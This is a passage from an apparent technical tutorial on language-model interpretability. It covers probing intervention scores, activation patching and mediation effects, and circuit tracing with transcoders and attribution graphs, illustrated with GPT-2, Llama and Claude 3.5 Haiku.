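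Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two worries into scores. *Completeness* measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes other properties. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the gap between a real task and a control task, is something else.) To compute them, Canby and colleagues train fresh probes on separate data and apply them to the altered vectors. For a removal,

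$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P},\, U), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{P}_{\text{other}},\, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the fresh probe's probabilities after the intervention, and $U$ gives each of the $k$ possible values the same probability. $P_{\text{other}}$ and $\hat{P}_{\text{other}}$ are the probabilities for another property before and after the intervention. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences, and $m$ is the largest distance possible. Suppose a researcher removes the distinction between singular and plural, but a fresh probe still gives "plural" a probability of 80%. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.3 = 0.4$.

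Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy". The target property was the subject's number, and the other property was the number of the distracting noun, "keys". In the last layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves the vector to the opposite value instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Nonlinear methods could also change the subject's number almost completely, but scored 0.40 or lower for selectivity. They did better in the first nine layers, so the ranking doesn't hold throughout the model.

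Switching a property works better than erasing it, possibly because an erased vector corresponds to nothing the model ever computes. Canby and colleagues point out, for example, that English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural. The fresh probes weren't trained on such vectors either. A switched vector has an obvious counterpart, the same sentence with "boys".

These scores still depend on probes, so an intervention can count as complete even if the model retains the information in a form the probes miss. AlterRep's near-total effect on verb agreement also comes from the last layer, where little of the model remains for the intervention to affect, as with Ding and Zhang's projection at layer 27. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B Instruct and the much smaller Pythia 70M. Its new method reached perfect completeness there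 but was not always the most selective.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement activation from a real run of the model, so the experimenter doesn't have to construct one to represent a user with no nationality. It needs a *clean* prompt that produces the behaviour and a similar *corrupted* prompt that doesn't produce it. For the breakfast question, the clean prompt could begin "I'm Turkish" and the corrupted one "I'm French". The experimenter could measure the behaviour as the logit of "menemen" minus the logit of "omelette".

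In the clean run, the researcher saves the model's internal activity, and the logit difference is, say, 4. In the corrupted run it is −2. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the French prompt again but overwrites the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector saved from the Turkish run. Suppose this gives 2.5. The usual score, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* also uses, is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

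$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the whole difference. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer and position and plot the scores as a map.

A patch somewhere else could also score 0.75, so the score is not a share of the mechanism. The score also depends on the measure. If "menemen" and "omelette" were the only two words, the same three runs would give "menemen" probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%, and a score of 0.93. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences, but warn that a patch can raise them just by breaking the model. If a patch left the model with no preference between the two dishes, the difference would be 0 and the score 0.33, even though the patch had restored nothing Turkish. They therefore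 advise also looking at the two logits separately.

The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. If the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that process the difference between the two people, but it misses components that register that both prompts ask about a political leader, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

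*Denoising* copies clean activity into the corrupted run and tests sufficiency, while *noising* copies corrupted activity into the clean run and tests necessity. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can give completely different results, using a toy circuit in which component C feeds the output and depends on A and B.

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
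|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | nothing happens | the behaviour stops |
| C needs either A or B | the behaviour returns | nothing happens |

A researcher who tried only one direction could miss both A and B. In denoising, a vector copied from layer 20 of the clean run already reflects everything the earlier layers computed to produce it, so restoring it can bring back the answer even while those layers in the corrupted run still process the wrong nationality.

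### Total, direct and indirect effects

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes patching as an application of causal mediation analysis, a general framework for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*. Vig and colleagues (2020) used it to study gender bias in language models, with individual neurons among the mediators.

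Write $Y(n, m)$ for the logit difference when the prompt states nationality $n$ but the mediator has the value it would take for nationality $m$. With T for Turkish and F for French, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = Y(T,T) - Y(F,F)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(F,T) - Y(F,F)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(T,F) - Y(F,F)$$

The total effect in the example is $4 - (-2) = 6$. The patched run gave $Y(F,T) = 2.5$, so the indirect effect through the patched vector is $2.5 - (-2) = 4.5$. Measuring the direct effect requires one more run, with the Turkish prompt and the French vector. If that run gives 1, the direct effect is $1 - (-2) = 3$. "Direct" only means that the effect bypasses this mediator, and it may still pass through hundreds of other components.

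The indirect and direct effects here add up to 7.5, whereas they would add up to the total effect of 6 if the model simply summed the contributions of the two routes. The routes overlap here, and each can produce part of the other's effect. Noising the same vector lowers the difference from 4 to 1, a loss of 3, while denoising it gains 4.5, so the vector looks more sufficient than necessary.

### Backup components and redundant copies

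This kind of overlap occurs in real models. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention heads, the *name movers*, copy the name from earlier in the sentence. When a researcher ablates a name mover, backup heads that previously did little copying start to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head normally adds 3 to the logit difference, removing it then lowers the difference by only 0.9. The head would look much less important than it is, though the effect is usually still visible.

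Redundant copies of a representation can hide the fact that a network uses it. In the small network described earlier, the two internal numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal $z$. If the output is instead the larger of the two, then when $z = 1$, setting either number to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. So when a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may be both at the patched site and elsewhere. This makes it unsafe to infer from an unchanged output, as *PatchLens* does, that the information lies elsewhere.

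One solution is to change several components together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of $n$ interacting components would take $2^n$ runs. Twenty components would need about a million.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine the simplest case, in which component A feeds component B. Suppose that patching B moves the logit difference by 0.5. Would B still contribute 0.5 if A had changed? Patching A and B one at a time generally can't answer this, because two mechanisms can agree on every single patch and disagree when both components change. Their test uses four runs. They measure the effect of replacing B's output with A left alone, measure it again with A changed, and take the difference:

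$$\big[Y(A', B') - Y(A', B)\big] - \big[Y(A, B') - Y(A, B)\big]$$

A prime marks a replaced output, and the experimenter sets B's output in every run. Kadu and colleagues ran this test on a name mover in GPT-2 small and an earlier head that influences it. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. The effect measured with a single patch therefore still held when the earlier head changed, and a repeat on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. They still call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

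### Noise-and-restore tracing and the editing test

Noise-and-restore tracing made patching well known. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The noise they added to the subject was typically three times the normal spread of the token vectors. The results pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. By that token, the model has processed the full name, such as "Space Needle", and can start to retrieve its location.

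*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching* compares adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When five neighbouring MLP layers were restored at a time, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, the effect looked more localized with swapping, so noise doesn't always exaggerate localization.

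A likely reason for the disagreement is that noise produces vectors that never occur when the model processes ordinary text, so parts of the model stop working normally. In the John and Mary task, one head in GPT-2 small's first layer normally helps by detecting that a name has occurred twice. Under noise this behaviour largely disappeared, and by two of the three measures the head seemed to harm the answer. The paper recommends swaps because replacing one name with another leaves an ordinary sentence. Results also depend on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that with slightly less noise the model can recover the right answer without any patch.

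Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the weights of an MLP layer in the region they had found. The success of these edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, however, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing was a poor guide to where editing works. Edits could also succeed in layers where restoring activity had little effect.

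An edit has to write the new fact into the residual stream before the output, strongly enough to override the old one. Many layers can do that, regardless of which layer supplied the old fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer. We can still use noise-and-restore tracing to find which activations restored an answer on a given prompt.

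### In-context learning: a task spread over many positions

Cases where probes and patches disagree outright show how far a probe can mislead. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found such a case for in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct five worked examples of one of eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it, or naming its opposite, followed by a new word. The model was at least 96% accurate on every task.

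Cheng and Zhang's simple probe identified the task from the last token of the examples with 100% accuracy at each of the three layers they report. At the first token of the new word, its accuracy peaked at 83%. They then averaged the activity at each of these positions over ten prompts for one task and inserted the average into prompts for another. If the position carried the task, the model should have switched to the first task, but it never did, at either position, in any of the 28 layers. The model's accuracy also stayed at 100% when they replaced the vector at the end of the examples with zeros at layer 14.

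Replacing the vectors at many positions together had a different result. At layer 8, when they replaced the vectors at all the example tokens of word-repeating prompts with vectors from capitalising prompts, the model capitalised the new word in 96% of 50 tests. Replacing only the vectors at the example answers gave 94%, while replacing only those at the example inputs gave 0%. Replacing the vectors in just the last of the five examples also gave 0%. By layer 16, even the full replacement had almost no effect.

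The 96% comes from one of the best pairs of tasks. Across all 56 ordered pairs the average was 16.7%, with seven pairs at 50% or more and 40 below 10%. For the pair that reached 96%, the rate in three other small models was between 40% and 90%, on ten tests each. Even for capitalising and repeating, the vectors may not have transferred the task itself. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answers reduced the transfer to zero, so Cheng and Zhang conclude that the examples carry templates for the output's format. When the vectors were inserted in shuffled positions as a control, the output still switched in 55% of tests, compared with 95% in the right order.

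Redundancy explains much of this. If each of the five examples reveals the task, replacing one leaves four that still indicate the original task. No single example is then necessary, or enough to override the others. The 100% probe accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since a probe at the end of the examples may only have to tell a capitalised word from a number.

The query position gave the opposite result to the examples. Adding noise at the first token of the new word removed between 53% and 100% of the model's accuracy in layers 0 to 14, but inserting the other task's activity there never switched the task. The position is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The noise could have destroyed the word the model needed to process. The model also gives its answer from a later token, which can still attend to the untouched examples. The single-position patches did not cover that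 final token, so they don't rule out that the model combines the task information there.

### Chameleon-7B and BAGEL: two readable directions

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on images use what they learned from those images when solving problems in plain text. For each model, they computed the direction from the average representation of images to the average representation of text, then projected out all or part of it while the model solved the problems.

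One study compared a spatial task with a logical one. In the spatial task, the model reads a list of steps and turns and decides whether they lead back to the start. In the logical task, it evaluates expressions built from "true", "false", "and" and "or".

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered spatial accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised logical accuracy by 5.6. Their measure of a selective effect is the difference between these two changes, 33.2 points. A probe using only the strength of this direction at layer 5 always identified which of the two tasks the model was working on.

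BAGEL has one path for understanding images and another for generating them, both feeding the same language model. A probe on the understanding path's direction distinguished the tasks with 73% accuracy at layer 27, well above the average for random directions. But removing 30% of that direction in layers 21 to 27 had no selective effect. The measure was −7.3 points, meaning that performance fell more on the control tasks than on the spatial ones, but the difference was not significant. Removing 50% gave −10.9, also not significant. Removing a block of 16 directions clearly reduced performance, but by more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7). The generation path's direction did have a selective effect, of 16.8 points, so BAGEL as a whole fits the pattern in Chameleon.

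The two tasks use different words, which makes them easy to distinguish with a probe, so we can't conclude that the probe was right about Chameleon and wrong about BAGEL. In Chameleon's early layers, it did at most about one standard deviation better than probes on random directions. The evidence is stronger in a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where random directions distinguished the tasks 82.5% of the time on average, while the direction whose removal had by far the strongest effect distinguished them only 54% of the time.

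Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried probes that couldn't rely on the difference in vocabulary. Using only the spatial questions, they trained probes on the whole vector to predict whether the route ended ahead of or behind the start. These probes were right 84% of the time in Chameleon at layer 5 and 83% in BAGEL at layer 27, against 67% for guessing. The directions they had removed predicted the same information poorly. So even where removing a direction worked, the model probably did not represent its position along that direction.

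The Chameleon result has better controls than most. Removing random directions had no comparable effect, even when each removal was as large as the original. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, changed spatial accuracy by only two points. But Chameleon's accuracy, which fell from 42% to about 14%, is puzzling because the spatial questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that had only lost the spatial information should still get about half of them right by guessing. Some of the drop must come from consistently wrong answers or from replies that were neither yes nor no.

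Trying to restore the information also gave ambiguous results. In a separate run, removing it at layer 5 lowered performance by 13.2 points, and adding a fixed amount of the direction at layer 6 recovered 8.0 points. Adding random directions of the same size recovered 6.8 points on average, with a wide spread. The removal tests support the claim that the direction is necessary, but there is no comparable evidence that this particular direction is sufficient.

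### What moved, and through which steps

A successful patch copies everything that differs between the two runs at the patched location. Suppose copying the vector at layer 20, at the end of the breakfast question, changes the output from "omelette" to "menemen". The vector might have carried the user's nationality, a preference for Turkish food, or the finished answer, and the patch would get the same score in each case. Patching a single direction instead of the whole vector narrows the possibilities, but it can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

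Choosing prompts carefully also helps. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the same sentence in Italian to find where the model represents the language, and from a sentence about the Louvre to find where it handles the landmark. Each pair tests one difference that the researcher thought of in advance, so a patch between a Turkish and a French user cannot reveal that the model also uses information about how much time the user has in the morning.

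The score also doesn't show the route by which a component affects the output. Component A may change what B writes, or it may write to the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, because a change to A spreads to everything after it. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one chosen component and holds the other routes fixed, so it can test whether A acts through B. But researchers have to choose which connections to test, and a large model has a great many. Even when they find that A affects B, they still have to work out what B read from A's output.

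## How circuit tracing maps the route to the output

Path patching tests one chosen connection at a time, whereas circuit tracing estimates all the direct connections between the features active on a prompt, then discards those that matter little for the output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. Because the original model's MLP layers make connections too hard to trace, they train a substitute for those layers, built from sparse features, and trace the connections there.

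### Imitating a computation instead of describing a state

Sparse autoencoders also produce features, but they are awkward for tracing. Suppose a researcher trains one autoencoder on the activity entering an MLP layer and finds a "Dallas" feature, then trains another on the activity leaving it and finds a "Texas" feature. The two features are connected through the MLP, and each typically involves a great many of its neurons. Suppose one of these neurons outputs $\max(0,\ d + s - 1)$, where $d$ is 1 if the text mentions Dallas and $s$ is 1 if it mentions a state. Removing Dallas lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0 when $s$ is 1, but changes nothing when $s$ is 0. The researcher can therefore infer little about the strength of the connection on one prompt from its strength on another.

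Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this with a *transcoder*. An autoencoder takes in a vector and learns to reproduce that same vector. A transcoder takes in what the MLP takes in and learns to produce what the MLP produces:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

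Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert MLP(x) - TC(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises differences from the real MLP's output, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Each feature has an *encoder vector*, which determines how active it is, and a *decoder vector*, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The nonlinearity now sits inside each feature. Between the decoder of one feature and the encoder of a later one, at the same token, there is only addition. The direct contribution of feature $i$ to the input of feature $j$ is therefore

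$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot u_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the first and $u_j$ is the encoder vector of the second. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product $d_i \cdot u_j$ is fixed once training ends.

The fixed part is useful in its own right. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature responds to European surnames, mostly Polish ones, without looking at a single text in which it was active. (The label is rough, as "-oglu" is a Turkish ending and "-chenko" a Ukrainian one.)

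Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia 410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random autoencoder features.

### Features that write to many layers

Dunefsky and colleagues trained each transcoder on a single layer. When every layer has its own transcoder, the same concept tends to recur across layers. In many transformers the residual stream grows with depth, so an early layer's output becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven consecutive features that all represented Copenhagen.

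They therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of the features that read there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 1.5, an input of 5 gives an activation of 5, and an input of 1 gives 0. The transcoder then estimates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ by adding up what all features from that layer and earlier ones write to it:

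$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

All layers train together. The loss again has two parts, one for accuracy and one for sparsity:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

The true MLP output is $y^{\ell}$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts active features and increases little when a highly active feature becomes more active. Multiplying each activation by the size of the feature's decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to compensate.

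Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

The cross-layer design replaced the chain of Copenhagen features with features that all read at layer 1. In a pair of graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the substitute no longer has the same layer-by-layer structure as the model. If the model passes Copenhagen through several stages and changes it along the way, the graph won't show that.

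Each feature also needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take roughly 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours. A team does this training once per model and can then trace as many prompts as it likes.

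### A replacement model for one prompt

The *replacement model* uses the transcoder's features in place of all the MLP layers. At each MLP, it computes the features that read at that layer and replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's estimate. Small errors build up from layer to layer. Even with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's in only about half of the test cases.

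For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model* that reproduces the original exactly. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. At every token position and layer, they add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's estimate. These error terms are constants specific to the prompt.

They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each head copies from each position. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before each attention and MLP layer, and this divisor normally changes whenever the stream does.

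Freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators makes the direct effects between features linear. An attention head with fixed weights multiplies its input by fixed matrices and adds up the results, and dividing by a fixed number is also linear. Doubling a feature's activation therefore doubles what it contributes to the encoder input of any later feature, along paths that pass through no other feature. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

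Because the local replacement model freezes attention, it shows what information heads moved between positions but not why they read from those positions, which is sometimes the most interesting part of the computation.

### Nodes and edges

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use four types of node:

- input nodes, one for each token of the prompt
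- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position
- error nodes, for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder missed
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens, enough of them to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that leads back to an error node stops there.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

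$$E_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. To get $w_{s \to t}$, one adds up every direct route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes stay in the stream at one position, and others pass through attention heads to a later position. None of them passes through another feature. An effect of Dallas on Austin by way of Texas therefore appears as two edges, while an effect that skips Texas has an edge of its own.

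Because everything between features is linear, the total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives input from three sources.

| Source | Activation | Linear weight | Edge to "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Total input | | | 5.0 |

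If 5.0 is above the threshold, the Texas feature's activation is also 5.0, and the graph accounts for all of it. Patching doesn't guarantee a full accounting, because the effects it measures can overlap, as in the breakfast example.

The method also takes less compute than testing every edge by path patching. One backward pass from a target node gives all the edges into that node, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. Path patching would need at least one run per edge, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

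### Influence along all paths

To find which nodes matter most for the output, we need to combine direct and indirect effects. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. These values form a matrix $A$ with a row for each target and a column for each source. In the table above, 4.0 of the Texas feature's 5.0 units of input come from Dallas, so the entry in the Texas row and Dallas column is 0.8.

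Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, since each entry of $A^2$ adds up the products of edges along every path of length two. $A^3$ does the same for three steps, and so on. Total influence is the sum over all path lengths:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms, because edges only run forward through the model and no path can be longer than the graph.

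Suppose that Austin, the output, gets 0.5 of its input from Texas and 0.2 directly from Dallas. The remaining 0.3, like the remaining 0.2 of Texas's input, comes from nodes that the example leaves out. In the order Dallas, Texas, Austin,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

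The only two-step path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, with strength $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Adding the direct edge gives Dallas a total influence on Austin of $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$. Two thirds of that goes through Texas.

These numbers rank nodes, but they don't predict what an intervention would do. Because they use absolute values, they don't distinguish promoting an output from suppressing it. If the direct edge from Dallas worked against Austin, it would partly cancel the path through Texas, leaving a net effect of $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$, but the influence would still be 0.6. The numbers also don't account for thresholds. Without Dallas, the Texas feature in the table would receive 1.0 instead of 5.0. If its threshold were 1.5, it would switch off, and Austin would lose the 0.5 that comes from Texas as well as the direct 0.2, a total of 0.7, which is more than the influence score.

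### Pruning and supernodes

The researchers then remove most of the graph. They score each node by its influence on the output nodes, giving more likely tokens more weight, and keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's score, and keep the highest-scoring edges that make up 98% of the total. In the small example, the edge from Texas to Austin scores 0.5, the one from Dallas to Texas scores $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the direct edge from Dallas to Austin scores 0.2.

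These settings, which Ameisen and colleagues chose by hand, typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The first threshold strongly affects how many nodes remain. For one prompt about an invented acronym, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. Graphs for longer prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning.

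Researchers then have to work out what the features stand for. Some respond to particular words, and others, mostly in late layers, promote particular next tokens. A feature that promotes "Austin" gets the label "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are harder to label. Researchers look at the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph.

Several features often play the same role on a given prompt. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings or contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym. Researchers therefore group such features by hand into a *supernode*, drawn as a single box. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

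The grouping depends on the researcher's judgement and takes time. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post about automating this step, cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced user. The simple diagrams in published papers come from this work and leave out most of the graph.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin", which it gave a probability of 98%. As in the menemen example, the model might have reached the answer through an intermediate step, in this case Texas, or it might have memorised it.

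The researchers sorted the features in the graph into supernodes:

- "Capital" contained four features that respond most strongly to that exact word, along with more general ones. One of these is also active on the equivalent words in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German.
- "Texas" contained features for various subjects connected with the state, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin.
- "Say a capital" contained features that promote the names of capitals. One favours US state capitals, and another is often active just before names such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra.
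- "Say Austin" included a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas. The researchers grouped it by its effect on this prompt, which was to promote the token "Austin".

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. Texas and "say a capital" then both raise the score of "Austin", partly through direct edges to the output and partly by activating "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has a shortcut, an edge that runs straight from Dallas to "say Austin". So it contains both mechanisms the researchers had considered.

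To test this in the original model, they inhibited one supernode at a time, setting its features to minus two times their normal activation. Setting them to zero often isn't enough to change the output, perhaps because the features capture only part of what the model is doing. The researchers first run the model normally and record the output of every MLP layer. In a second run, they replace the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer with the recorded ones plus the change in the altered features' contribution. After that layer, the model computes normally.

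When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" features, the activity of the "Texas" and "say Austin" supernodes fell to zero, while the others stayed at at least 88% of their normal activity. The model's top answers became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%). It still named a state capital, but for the wrong state, as one would expect if the request for a capital and the identity of the state follow separate paths through the model. Inhibiting "capital" reduced the activity of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

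Some of the agreement between features is automatic. Up to the chosen layer, the altered features affect later ones through the same fixed weights that define the graph's edges, so the direct effects must match. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

In their best test, they replaced the intermediate step. They ran the model on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", built a second graph, and found the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They repeated this with features from four other prompts.

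| City in the other prompt | Features inserted in place of Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain these answers. Some later part of the model must combine a place with a request for a capital. The places that are not US states needed a stronger push, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that they fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. A feature set at eight times its normal strength might also affect the output through routes that the model rarely uses. Still, a crude push towards China could have produced "Shanghai" or "China", so the answer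 "Beijing" suggests that the request for a capital still affected the output.

The swaps don't show how much each route normally contributes. The Dallas features remained active throughout, and so presumably did the shortcut, but the strongly inhibited Texas features were also suppressing "Austin". The shortcut may still contribute substantially to the usual 98%, even though it was overridden here. Removing only the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin", while leaving the Texas features unchanged, would be a more informative test.

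### What a probe for "Texas" would have found

If a researcher had instead trained a linear probe for Texas on sentences about cities in different states, it would very likely have succeeded on the Dallas prompt, because the Texas features were active and their decoders write fixed directions into the residual stream. If some cities had been held out of training, the probe could also have shown that the model represents the state and not just the names of the cities in the training set.

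But the probe's result would have been the same if the model had associated Texas with Dallas without using Texas to reach the answer. The probe would also have revealed neither the shortcut nor the separate route by which "capital" becomes "say a capital". Ablating the probe's direction could have shown that the answer depends on Texas, but not that Texas combines with the request for a capital at a later step.

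A researcher also has to think of Texas before probing for it. In a joint review with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath class probes as supervised methods, which test a specific hypothesis, and attribution graphs as unsupervised ones, which can suggest hypotheses. This advantage is small in the Dallas case, since most people would guess the intermediate step, but it matters more when nobody knows what the steps are.

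Conversely, a probe can find information that a graph leaves out. If the transcoder had learned no feature for Texas, information about the state would have been part of an error node, and the path from Dallas would have seemed to break off. A probe trained on the residual stream could still have found that information, because it doesn't depend on the transcoder's dictionary.

### One prompt at a time

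The graph for the Dallas prompt explains one prediction. In their review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare such graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on a particular input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds other pairs of numbers, and the Dallas graph doesn't show how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

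Ameisen and colleagues tried to get around this by reading the weights between features directly, since those are the same for every prompt, but they ran into interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, and the weight can be large even if the two features are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to features with no clear relation to games.

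They got better results by multiplying each weight $V_{ij}$, from source $i$ to target $j$, by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

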